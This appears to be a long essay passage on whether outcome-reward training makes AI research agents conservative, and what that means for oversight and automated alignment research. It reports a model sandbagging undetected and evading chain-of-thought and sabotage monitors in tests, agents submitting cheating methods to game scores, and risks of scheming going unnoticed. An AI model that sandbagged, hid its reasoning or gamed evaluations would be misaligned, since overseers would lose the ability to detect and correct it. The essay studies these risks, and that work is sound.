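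Choosing the score also takes human work. AlphaEvolve's users supply a problem statement, a simple program and the scoring code. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) could usually prepare these in a few hours for the mathematics problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Preparation can take much longer when problems are less well defined, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding rewards that led the system to valid solutions.

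### Waiting for a rare success

Suppose a model proposes a particular approach from outside the paradigm once in 10,000 attempts. Most versions of the approach contain a mistake or need tuning, so it beats the established method in one trial out of 100. An outcome reward then reinforces the approach once in a million attempts.

An event with a one-in-a-million chance would have happened about five times in AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games. Experiments take far more compute than games of Go. The ASI-ARCH search for attention designs used about 11 GPU hours per experiment, so a million experiments would take about 11 million GPU hours. If each attempt at writing a paper used the full $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for an agent's model use, a million attempts would cost $3 billion.

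The approach would probably disappear long before its first success. Suppose the mature rival earns a reward of 1 in half of its trials. Training compares each attempt with the average, which is about 0.5. The new approach falls below that average in 99 of its 100 trials, and each time training makes it rarer. A success would have to earn a reward of more than 50 to make up for those losses. A scientist might accept those odds because one great result can be worth a hundred failures, but a standard outcome reward favors the approach with the best average result.

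A KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point, slows this decline but also slows a recovery. Under the formula for the ideal trained model, a reward lead of Δ multiplies the odds of an approach by exp(Δ/β), where β is the penalty's weight. An approach that starts at 2% against a rival's 98% draws level when exp(Δ/β) = 49, so it needs a lead of about 3.9β. With β at 0.25 and rewards between 0 and 1, that lead is 0.97, so the new approach must succeed nearly always and the rival almost never. An approach that starts at one in 10,000 needs a lead of about 9.2β. A smaller β reduces the required lead, but it also lets a rare approach decline faster while it earns less reward than its rival.

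Chance in sampling also gradually reduces variety, even among equally good answers. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that this happens even when training penalises every answer equally. They propose a penalty that preserves the mix of correct answers and lets rewards rise more freely, but it can't protect an approach that hasn't yet produced a correct answer.

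Defenders of outcome rewards can reply that a model doesn't have to make a discovery all at once. In their path-finding task, Wang and colleagues proved that rewarding right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0 amounts to imitating the model's own successes. This improves on ordinary imitation because those successes can include paths missing from the original data, and the model explores further from there. Suppose a discovery takes three steps, each with a 1% chance. If the model has to get all three right in one attempt, it succeeds once in a million attempts. If each step is rewarded separately, and training makes it common before the model looks for the next, about 300 attempts are enough.

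AlphaGo Zero could get from random play to unknown corner sequences because small improvements won more games. In research, people sometimes have to design the rewards for small improvements themselves. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to Ramsey numbers, where progress means finding a larger network of points that contains neither of two forbidden patterns. Each program had to return a network and a larger "prospect" that could contain forbidden patterns. It earned a bonus that shrank with the number of those patterns, so near misses received partial credit. Partial credit is harder to design for a new paradigm, since nobody yet knows what would count as a near miss.

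Developers could also require many runs to use the rare approach from the start. If half of the runs do, it beats its rival once in 200 runs instead of once in a million. Someone has to name the approach first, but a model could compile a list of neglected approaches from old papers. Another option is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each step and can learn from attempts the model didn't make itself. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it also preserved several correct paths, although developers rarely use it for language models. Weaker models can also add variety. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones, perhaps because the cheap ones made different suggestions.

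### New approaches often start badly

A new approach can perform worse than an established one even if the model tries it often, because the established one benefits from years of tuning, well-tested code and, in machine learning, chips designed for it. Copernicus's astronomy predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's when it appeared in 1543. In the Go experiment, a judge who compared the two players in the first hours of training would have kept the one that imitated experts.

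Suppose that a mature method scores 90 and gains half a point with every round of research, while a new one scores 60 and gains two points. The new method catches up after 20 rounds. An agent that earns a reward after each round will see the new method lose 20 times in a row. How it should choose depends on how much it values later rounds. If a point one round later is worth γ times a point now, the new method's total advantage is

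Σ γᵗ(1.5*t* − 30),

summed over rounds *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is positive only if γ/(1 − γ) is more than 20, so γ has to be above about 0.952. An agent that discounts by 5% a round would stay with the mature method, and one that discounts by 4% would switch. The example is kind to the new method, because in real research nobody knows how fast it will improve.

Most research produces rewards slowly. A drug trial can take years, and it gives one result for hundreds of decisions, so a learning algorithm gets little information about which of them mattered. Developers therefore reward results that come sooner, such as the loss after a few minutes of training, but fast tests favour methods that already work with standard settings. Fast scores can also be wrong. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for competitive coding problems on private tests, they found that two of the four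 systems had overfitted to the public score on at least 30% of the problems.

Simulators are faster than laboratories, and Silver and Sutton recommend them for some tasks. But a materials simulator calculates strength from accepted physics, so a reward based on it depends on the field's assumptions, even though no expert judges the material. An agent that learns from the simulator can find materials that no expert would have considered, but it can't discover errors in that physics.

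In her talk, Raileanu reported that agents given open problems improve quickly and then level off, while human experts keep improving. Her example of a stepping stone was the vacuum tube, which engineers developed to amplify radio signals and which computers later needed. She proposes rewarding novelty and interest as well as performance, with a language model judging interest for now. This might protect an approach while its early results are weak, but it again relies on a judge that learned its taste from the literature.

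### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

All of this assumes that outcome rewards can make a language model do something it couldn't do before, which researchers dispute. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models use their existing abilities more reliably, without adding new ones.

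Suppose, for illustration, that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and that training produces a model that always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 5 and the trained model solves 80. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 (its chance of solving each one at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%), while the trained model still solves 80.

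Others replied that the training had been too short or the test misleading. *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reported that a small model trained for much longer on more varied tasks solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a base model with many attempts sometimes reaches the right number through bad reasoning, which makes it look more capable than it is. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented operations on text, then rewarded it for combining two at a time. The model could then handle longer combinations, so it had learned a new skill, though one made of familiar parts.

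I think part of the dispute is about what counts as new. If training raises the chance of a proof from one in a million to one in two, the base model could in principle have found it, but nobody would have seen it. For research, the time and money each attempt takes matter more than whether the result counts as new. A base model with 100 attempts may do better than a trained model with a narrower range of answers if checking is quick and easy, but the trained model is far more useful when each attempt takes a week in a laboratory. Neither side has tested the case relevant to paradigms, in which the required idea contradicts most of what the base model has read.

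### Training agents on research tasks

An agent could also learn from results across many research problems and apply what it learned to a new one. This requires a large supply of tasks. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five existing sets of tasks, the largest of which had 75.

Their generator, DiscoGen, takes working code from one of 14 areas of machine learning and removes some of its parts, such as the loss or the optimizer, for the agent to write. The agent tests its algorithm on some datasets, and its score comes from others that it never sees. With *m* removable parts, *d* datasets and *b* versions of the code, the number of tasks is

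6*b*(2ᵐ − 1)(3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1).

Three goals and two kinds of starting code give six combinations. At least one of the m parts must be missing, which gives 2ᵐ − 1 choices. Each dataset can be used for practice, for the final test or for neither, but at least one must be used for practice and at least one for the test. Language modelling, with three parts, four datasets and two versions, therefore has 6 × 2 × 7 × 50 = 4,200 tasks. The total across all areas is about 99 billion, but 97 billion of these come from one area with 17 datasets, and the median area has about 60,000. Many tasks are therefore closely related.

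On DiscoBench, a fixed selection of these tasks, three open-weight models produced working algorithms in 52% to 66% of attempts. Goldie and colleagues rated the results on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three-quarters of comparisons. On the unseen datasets, the standard code scored 1,144 and the best agent, running DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 998. The agents failed to match a well-known method that they could have written themselves. Stronger models would surely do better.

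Goldie and colleagues then tested whether results on some tasks could improve an agent's performance on others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the agent's instructions 30 times based on the agent's scores, while the agent's weights stayed the same. In the areas the agent had practised, its rating was 965 when all 30 rounds used the same task and 1,067 when each round used a different one. In areas held back from practice, the rating rose from 983 to 1,024, with overlapping margins of error. This is modest evidence that research experience carries over to new problems. It isn't yet evidence about reinforcement learning on research, which would change the weights.

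The design also limits how unconventional an agent can be. An agent that may only write the loss function has to accept that a network learns by reducing a loss. Tasks that remove every part at once allow much more freedom, but the three models produced working code for only 18% to 41% of them. When DeepSeek-V3.2 started from standard code instead of blank files, its success rate on a subset of areas rose from 75% to 92%, but its algorithms often stayed close to that code. If developers reward agents on tasks like these, agents will earn rewards most easily by making small changes.

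*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) describes SciDisco, a set of environments for training agents to make discoveries from data. One of its tests scores an agent's hypothesis by how well the context, variables and relationship match a known answer. This is a sensible way to check an analysis, but it has the same weakness as rewarding agreement with published papers.

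### Mathematics as the most favourable case

Mathematics avoids several of these problems. Fashion does not affect whether a proof is correct, a computer can check the proof if someone writes it in a formal language, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Outcome rewards therefore seem most likely to take models beyond the existing literature in mathematics.

In February 2025, Abram Demski and Cole Wyeth asked in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* Models had absorbed far more knowledge than any person could, yet seemed to have discovered almost nothing. One would expect a scholar who had read everything to notice a few connections that others had missed.

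AlphaEvolve appeared later in 2025, and Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. It also found a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem. Another system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AlphaEvolve's construction for a related problem inspired a paper by Tao.

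In 2026 the results came faster and depended less on searching for constructions. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists several from the first months of the year. The computer scientist Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an open problem about routes through a network that visit every point once. Woodruff and others worked with Gemini Deep Think on theoretical computer science, information theory and physics. DeepMind's Aletheia produced several papers with little human help. In May, as Jeannot reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

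Georgiev and colleagues write that experts with traditional tools could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements, and that its main advantage is that it can tackle many problems at once with little preparation. They found that it worked well on problems where a smooth score leads gradually to a solution, and sometimes poorly on others. The search programs it evolved were hard to interpret, but mathematicians could study the objects those programs found.

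The unit-distance result is better evidence against conservatism, because the model used tools from another branch of mathematics, the kind of connection that Demski and Wyeth found missing. But both the tools and the question already existed. By the definitions used here, the model went beyond the methods of one specialty but stayed within the paradigm of mathematics.

A machine-checked proof like the Kakeya one is almost certainly correct if the formal statement means what people think it means. Specialists have to check informal proofs carefully, and models can now write these proofs faster than specialists can read them. A proof checker can't establish that a method is new, so an apparent discovery may turn out to be in an old paper. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the people involved helped by choosing a promising problem or discarding bad attempts.

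It is also unclear how much outcome rewards contributed to these results. AlphaEvolve's language model wasn't trained on the results, and the newer models combine pretraining on human mathematics with several kinds of post-training. Isolating the effect would require giving a model and its base model the same open problems and the same number of attempts.

Even in mathematics, a proof checker tests only part of what mathematicians value. It accepts a trivial theorem as readily as a deep one, so people still decide which statements are worth proving. It also can't reward a new definition, because definitions are neither true nor false. A model that learns only from checked proofs will therefore get better at answering questions in the existing language of mathematics, but its training will do little to encourage it to invent a new one.

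## Conservative AI researchers as a safety asset or a limit on alignment research

Outcome rewards have so far mostly helped models do better research inside existing frameworks, so AI researchers may stay conservative for some time. That could make AI safer, because a system that keeps to familiar designs may build successors that people already know how to oversee. The same conservatism could also hold back alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, if alignment needs ideas nobody has published.

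### How conservatism could help safety

The argument that conservative AI researchers are good for safety has four steps:

1. The methods people use to oversee AI systems depend on how current systems work.
2. AI researchers that keep to the current paradigm will build successors that work in much the same way.
3. Today's oversight methods will therefore work on those successors too.
4. People will have more time to prepare for each new system and will meet fewer surprises.

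Reading a model's reasoning is the clearest example of a method that depends on current designs. Current models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and using that text as input for the next step. A person or another model can check the text for signs of planned misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations called this a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for safety. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only what a model does and says.

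Other methods also depend on current designs. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity, and some have found a direction in that activity that controls whether a language model refuses a request. Their tools might need rebuilding for a system that stored information differently. Evaluations record what a model does in staged situations, and most are designed for models that read and write text.

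Research agents have mostly produced designs, such as ASI-ARCH's attention layers, that resemble existing ones, though people had limited what the agents could change. If agents like these designed the next large model, it would probably still be a transformer that learns by gradient descent and reasons in text.

### Oversight can weaken inside the paradigm

The weak point of conservative AI research is the belief that methods that suit today's systems will also suit similar successors. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described leading models as poor at controlling what they write while reasoning. OpenAI called this reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it.

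Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test) without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

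These findings come mostly from tests that told the model to hide. OpenAI rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if some of those flags came from reading the chain of thought, a model that writes down less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. In a later update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

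The causes matter more for the argument than this one model does. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write, as proxies for how hard they are to monitor. Models reasoned better without writing if their base models had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that gave every actual next word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could both improve models' control over their writing.

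Better next-word prediction is about the most conventional aim in the field, and it seems to make models harder to oversee, though the evidence is imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI still expects monitoring to become harder as models scale up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's next release, quotes the company as finding GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, so behavioural tests may be losing value as well.

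The promise of fewer surprises has a similar problem, because surprises can also arise within the existing paradigm. In an article of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models get better at prediction, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI предложила ограничить мощность будущих нейросетей ради безопасности*. Once training reached a certain quality, OpenAI's models began to improve greatly at mathematics and cybersecurity, and the developers hadn't known in advance which abilities would emerge.

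The best defence of conservatism is that it would at least let people see oversight weakening. OpenAI could compare Astra with Sol because both reason in the same kind of text. A company that built an entirely different kind of system would have no earlier measurements for comparison. Pachocki wants leading companies to agree on measurable limits that they would not exceed until they had better ways to observe their models, and he proposes perplexity as a measure of abilities. A limit based on perplexity would mean little for a system that didn't learn by predicting text.

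Developers might also be able to restore the lost visibility through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a form of post-training that aims to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, even in its least readable attempts, without reducing its useful abilities. The training never uses a monitor's output, so the model doesn't learn from it which monitor to fool. Even so, no training objective can guarantee that the model won't learn to produce reasoning that only looks easy to monitor. Another option is to use a smaller model with a longer chain of thought, which is easier to monitor but uses more computation. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one.

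### People choose new designs too

People could still choose an unusual design even if an AI researcher never proposed one. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that Astra uses recurrent depth in part of its network. An ordinary transformer passes the input through each layer once before writing its next piece of text. A transformer with recurrent depth, or looped transformer, feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times without producing any text. For example, a network with 100 layers that runs 30 of them three times does 160 layers' worth of computation for each piece of text, with the weights of only 100. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which is a strong incentive to use them when customers complain about costs.

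Pachocki said that OpenAI had kept the change small. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes him as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Suppose a problem needs 40 times as many sequential steps as GPT-4 can do before writing something down. GPT-4 would have to write at least 40 pieces of text, and a model twice as deep would have to write at least 20, so much of the reasoning would still appear in the text.

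Several of the experts in Kahn's article worry more about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki himself co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns about the legibility of its models. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that their concerns played no part in the dismissals.

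Looping is also fairly conventional by machine learning standards. It keeps the transformer, gradient descent and text prediction, and published studies already describe it. An agent told to cut computing costs could easily propose it. But it changes the assumption that a model has to write down most of its thinking, and that assumption matters mainly to overseers. A researcher can therefore be conservative by the standards of its own field and still undermine methods that researchers in another field rely on.

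Conservatism doesn't guarantee more time to adapt oversight, either. Suppose people need a year to adapt their oversight to each new generation of models, and human researchers produce one generation a year, so people keep up. If conservative AI researchers instead produce a generation every six months, each so similar to the last that adapting takes only eight months, people fall two months further behind with every generation, even though each one surprises them less.

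Developers could test the benefit by asking agents and human engineers for more efficient or more capable designs, without mentioning oversight, and then measuring how easy the resulting models are to monitor. If the agents' models were easier to monitor than equally capable models designed by people, conservatism would be helping.

### Alignment may need concepts the literature lacks

The opposing argument is that conservative AI researchers would hold back alignment research. Published research may not contain the concepts needed to align systems much more capable than people. If it doesn't, models trained on it would write competent papers along familiar lines, and reviewers with the same assumptions would approve them. A developer could then mistake a large amount of sound-looking work for a solution to alignment.

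Some alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it hasn't settled on shared problems and standards. Kuhn described optics before Newton the same way, with rival schools that each started again from the foundations. If the description is right, a model has no single paradigm of alignment to inherit. It may instead pick up the assumptions of whichever school publishes most, which is probably now the one that runs experiments on language models. A new school might need ideas that appear in only a few essays, or nowhere.

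In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical research, which experiments can check, from conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate. He expects AI systems to be able to do empirical research first, and thinks this could greatly help people with conceptual research. His goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thinks this effort could fail in many ways, including through AI systems deliberately undermining the work, but sees a real chance of success.

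This is the best reply to the bottleneck argument, because people could supply the concepts while AI systems did everything else. How much this would help depends on how large a share of the work the concepts are. If people have to do a fraction *f* of the work at their usual speed, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

With *f* at 20% and *s* at 10, research goes about 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could make it only 5 times as fast. That would still be very useful, unless capability research had no comparable bottleneck.

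Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less optimistic about the checking in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is scheming. Producing it involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a more capable one.

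Researchers in other fields have misjudged questions like this and later corrected themselves, as physicists did about the ether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on doing the same, because people might discover the mistake only after deploying a misaligned system. They also expect that an AI trained on human approval will tend to make errors that reviewers miss.

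Some worries about AI researchers are that they will be too original. They might make mistakes unlike any a human would make, or their safety assessments might drift towards unfamiliar concepts until people can't follow them. A conservative AI would cause less of this trouble, because experts could check its arguments more easily. But it would also leave out whatever the experts leave out. A developer may therefore have to choose between work that people can review and work that contains what the field is missing.

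Researchers could test the bottleneck argument by checking whether models can produce alignment concepts that people later found useful. For instance, they could take an open model trained only on text from before people discussed chain-of-thought monitorability, describe how reasoning models work, and ask what opportunities for oversight these models offer. The argument would gain support if the model rarely suggested monitoring the chain of thought but readily suggested new variants of existing tests.

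### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In the most detailed experiment so far, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten known alignment failures in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

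Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a method for training the model, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor, which was also Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor rejected methods that copied a stronger model or used test data. Approved methods trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the agents shared their scores and code.

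The score started from the fraction of possible improvement that a method achieved on each safety benchmark:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

A model that started at 0.6 and reached 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed, which penalizes uneven methods. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0.20, and a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

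For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations with an automated auditor, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best of their 30 ideas on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150.

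The comparison favours the agents. They could revise a method after seeing its score, while the researchers got one attempt. An untested idea is more likely to leave one benchmark unimproved, which sets its score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also passing the check on general abilities. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Among 150 equally good methods, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value, compared with about 1.0 for the luckiest of four. Chen's team therefore reads the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

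The agents mostly chose conventional methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a well-known 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. Chen's team attributes this to the dominant literature on each problem. On two failures, though, the agents switched methods when another worked better. Variety of methods had no measurable connection with success. In a single run without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%. This fits Kuhn's view that knowing the tradition well makes researchers more productive, at least on problems the tradition has already defined.

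Two more agents could test a method only if an LLM judge rated it novel enough. The table shows the judge's novelty scores.

| Source of the method | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 36 | 41 |
| Agents' winning method | 39 | 42 |
| Agents' winning method with the novelty requirement | 64 | 66 |

The novel methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. With the automated auditor, the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents' usual methods seemed about as novel as the human ideas, so the study provides no evidence that the agents were more conservative than the people. However, the novelty scores are weak evidence because they came from a single LLM judge, and the people had been asked for methods that would do well on the same benchmarks.

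The measures could not reward a new concept. Every failure already had a name, a definition and several benchmarks, so an agent that noticed an eleventh kind would have received no credit for it. Chen's team acknowledges this and lists unknown and rare failures first among the ways automated alignment could go wrong. The team suggests training a model to forecast each generation's failures from information about the previous one. Accurate forecasts would be much better evidence against the bottleneck argument than higher scores on the ten benchmarks.

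A smaller experiment came closer to how a laboratory might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent could only create training data, not propose new training methods.

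### Whether capability research gains more

Conservatism might not change the balance between capability research and alignment research if it slowed both equally, but many people expect its effects to be unequal. Capability researchers can train a model, test it and try again, so they can use outcome rewards. Alignment researchers often can't directly observe whether a capable system will misbehave in a situation where it could do real harm, so their work depends more on somebody's approval.

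Suppose agents produce 20 unorthodox ideas in capability research and 20 in alignment research, and two in each field work. In capability research, benchmark tests identify both. If alignment reviewers approve one unorthodox idea in ten whether or not it works, there is an 81% chance that they reject both good ones. If the next model is also trained on their verdicts, it will propose fewer unorthodox ideas.

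A commenter on Carlsmith's essay went further, arguing that capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. The commenter reasoned that capability research can ultimately be judged by revenue, or by the world's production of chips and electricity, while alignment research has to be judged by fallible humans. Developers can also recover from a failed capability project and try again, which may be impossible after a failure of alignment.

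Results can be slow to measure even in alignment work with a clear score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner were able to try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 day-long tasks. It would need to run about 30,000 tasks without a failure, which would take one agent 82 years. The developer could run agents in parallel, so the obstacle is mainly the cost, which it would have to pay again for every method it tested.

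The evidence supports only part of this claim. Programs with clear scores to optimize have gone far beyond human practice in Go, but on open-ended machine-learning tasks, agents with clear scores mostly tuned and recombined known methods. For now, clear scores probably give capability research a bigger advantage in speed than in originality.

Plenty of alignment research can also be scored clearly. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that many alignment tasks are plausibly ordinary software and machine-learning engineering, such as debugging code and obtaining good data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI researchers could practise on projects completed after their training cutoff, whose answers they haven't seen. This might train judgement without relying on approval, but only on questions that people have already settled.

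A laboratory could test whether the effects are unequal by counting the serious failures that people find in each new model after automated safety research on it has finished. If that number grew with capability while safety benchmark scores kept rising, the agents would be improving what they could measure and missing the rest. If it stayed flat or fell, alignment research on problems with clear scores would be contributing more to safety than critics expect.

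### When one model family does most safety research

If a single family of models did most safety research, a flaw in their thinking could affect the whole field, whereas a flaw in one human researcher's thinking affects that person's papers. In the Anthropic study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, sorted the methods into families and looked for cheating. The checks caught 39 cheating attempts among 1,601 methods, and most of these attempts resubmitted a model in the hope of a lucky score. But a mistake that every Claude model made would pass through all of these stages.

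Bowkis and colleagues describe how such a flaw could distort a safety assessment even if every paper were reasonable. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in two chance that a new system is scheming, then reads ten studies that test for it. Each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000, because each result favours safety by three to one and 3¹⁰ is 59,049.

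Now suppose that all ten studies rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, each study has a 90% chance of reassuring the developer even when the system is scheming. Ten reassuring results then reduce the probability of scheming only to about 1 in 11, and another thousand studies based on the same theory would leave it there. More studies can therefore create a great deal of confidence without adding much information.

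Different models often propose similar ideas, so using models from several companies would have limited benefit. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that AI safety researchers should treat the loss of diversity in models' outputs as a central concern. A laboratory that wanted independent lines of research might also have to accept slower progress on each. In a single run on sycophancy where Chen's team stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%.

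However, human safety researchers also share training, frameworks and employers. A blind spot in a model is in one respect easier to fix than one in a profession, because an outsider can report it to the developer, and one round of retraining could correct every copy. But someone has to find it first, so people who don't rely on the same models would need to keep doing some of the research.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could show how much the blind spots overlap. One team has an agent hide errors in research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. Researchers could give the same papers to reviewers from the agent's own model family, to models from other companies and to human experts, and count how often they miss the same errors. If models from one family missed the same errors far more often than expected by chance, while the other reviewers caught them,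 a laboratory would have a good reason not to let one family check its own safety research.
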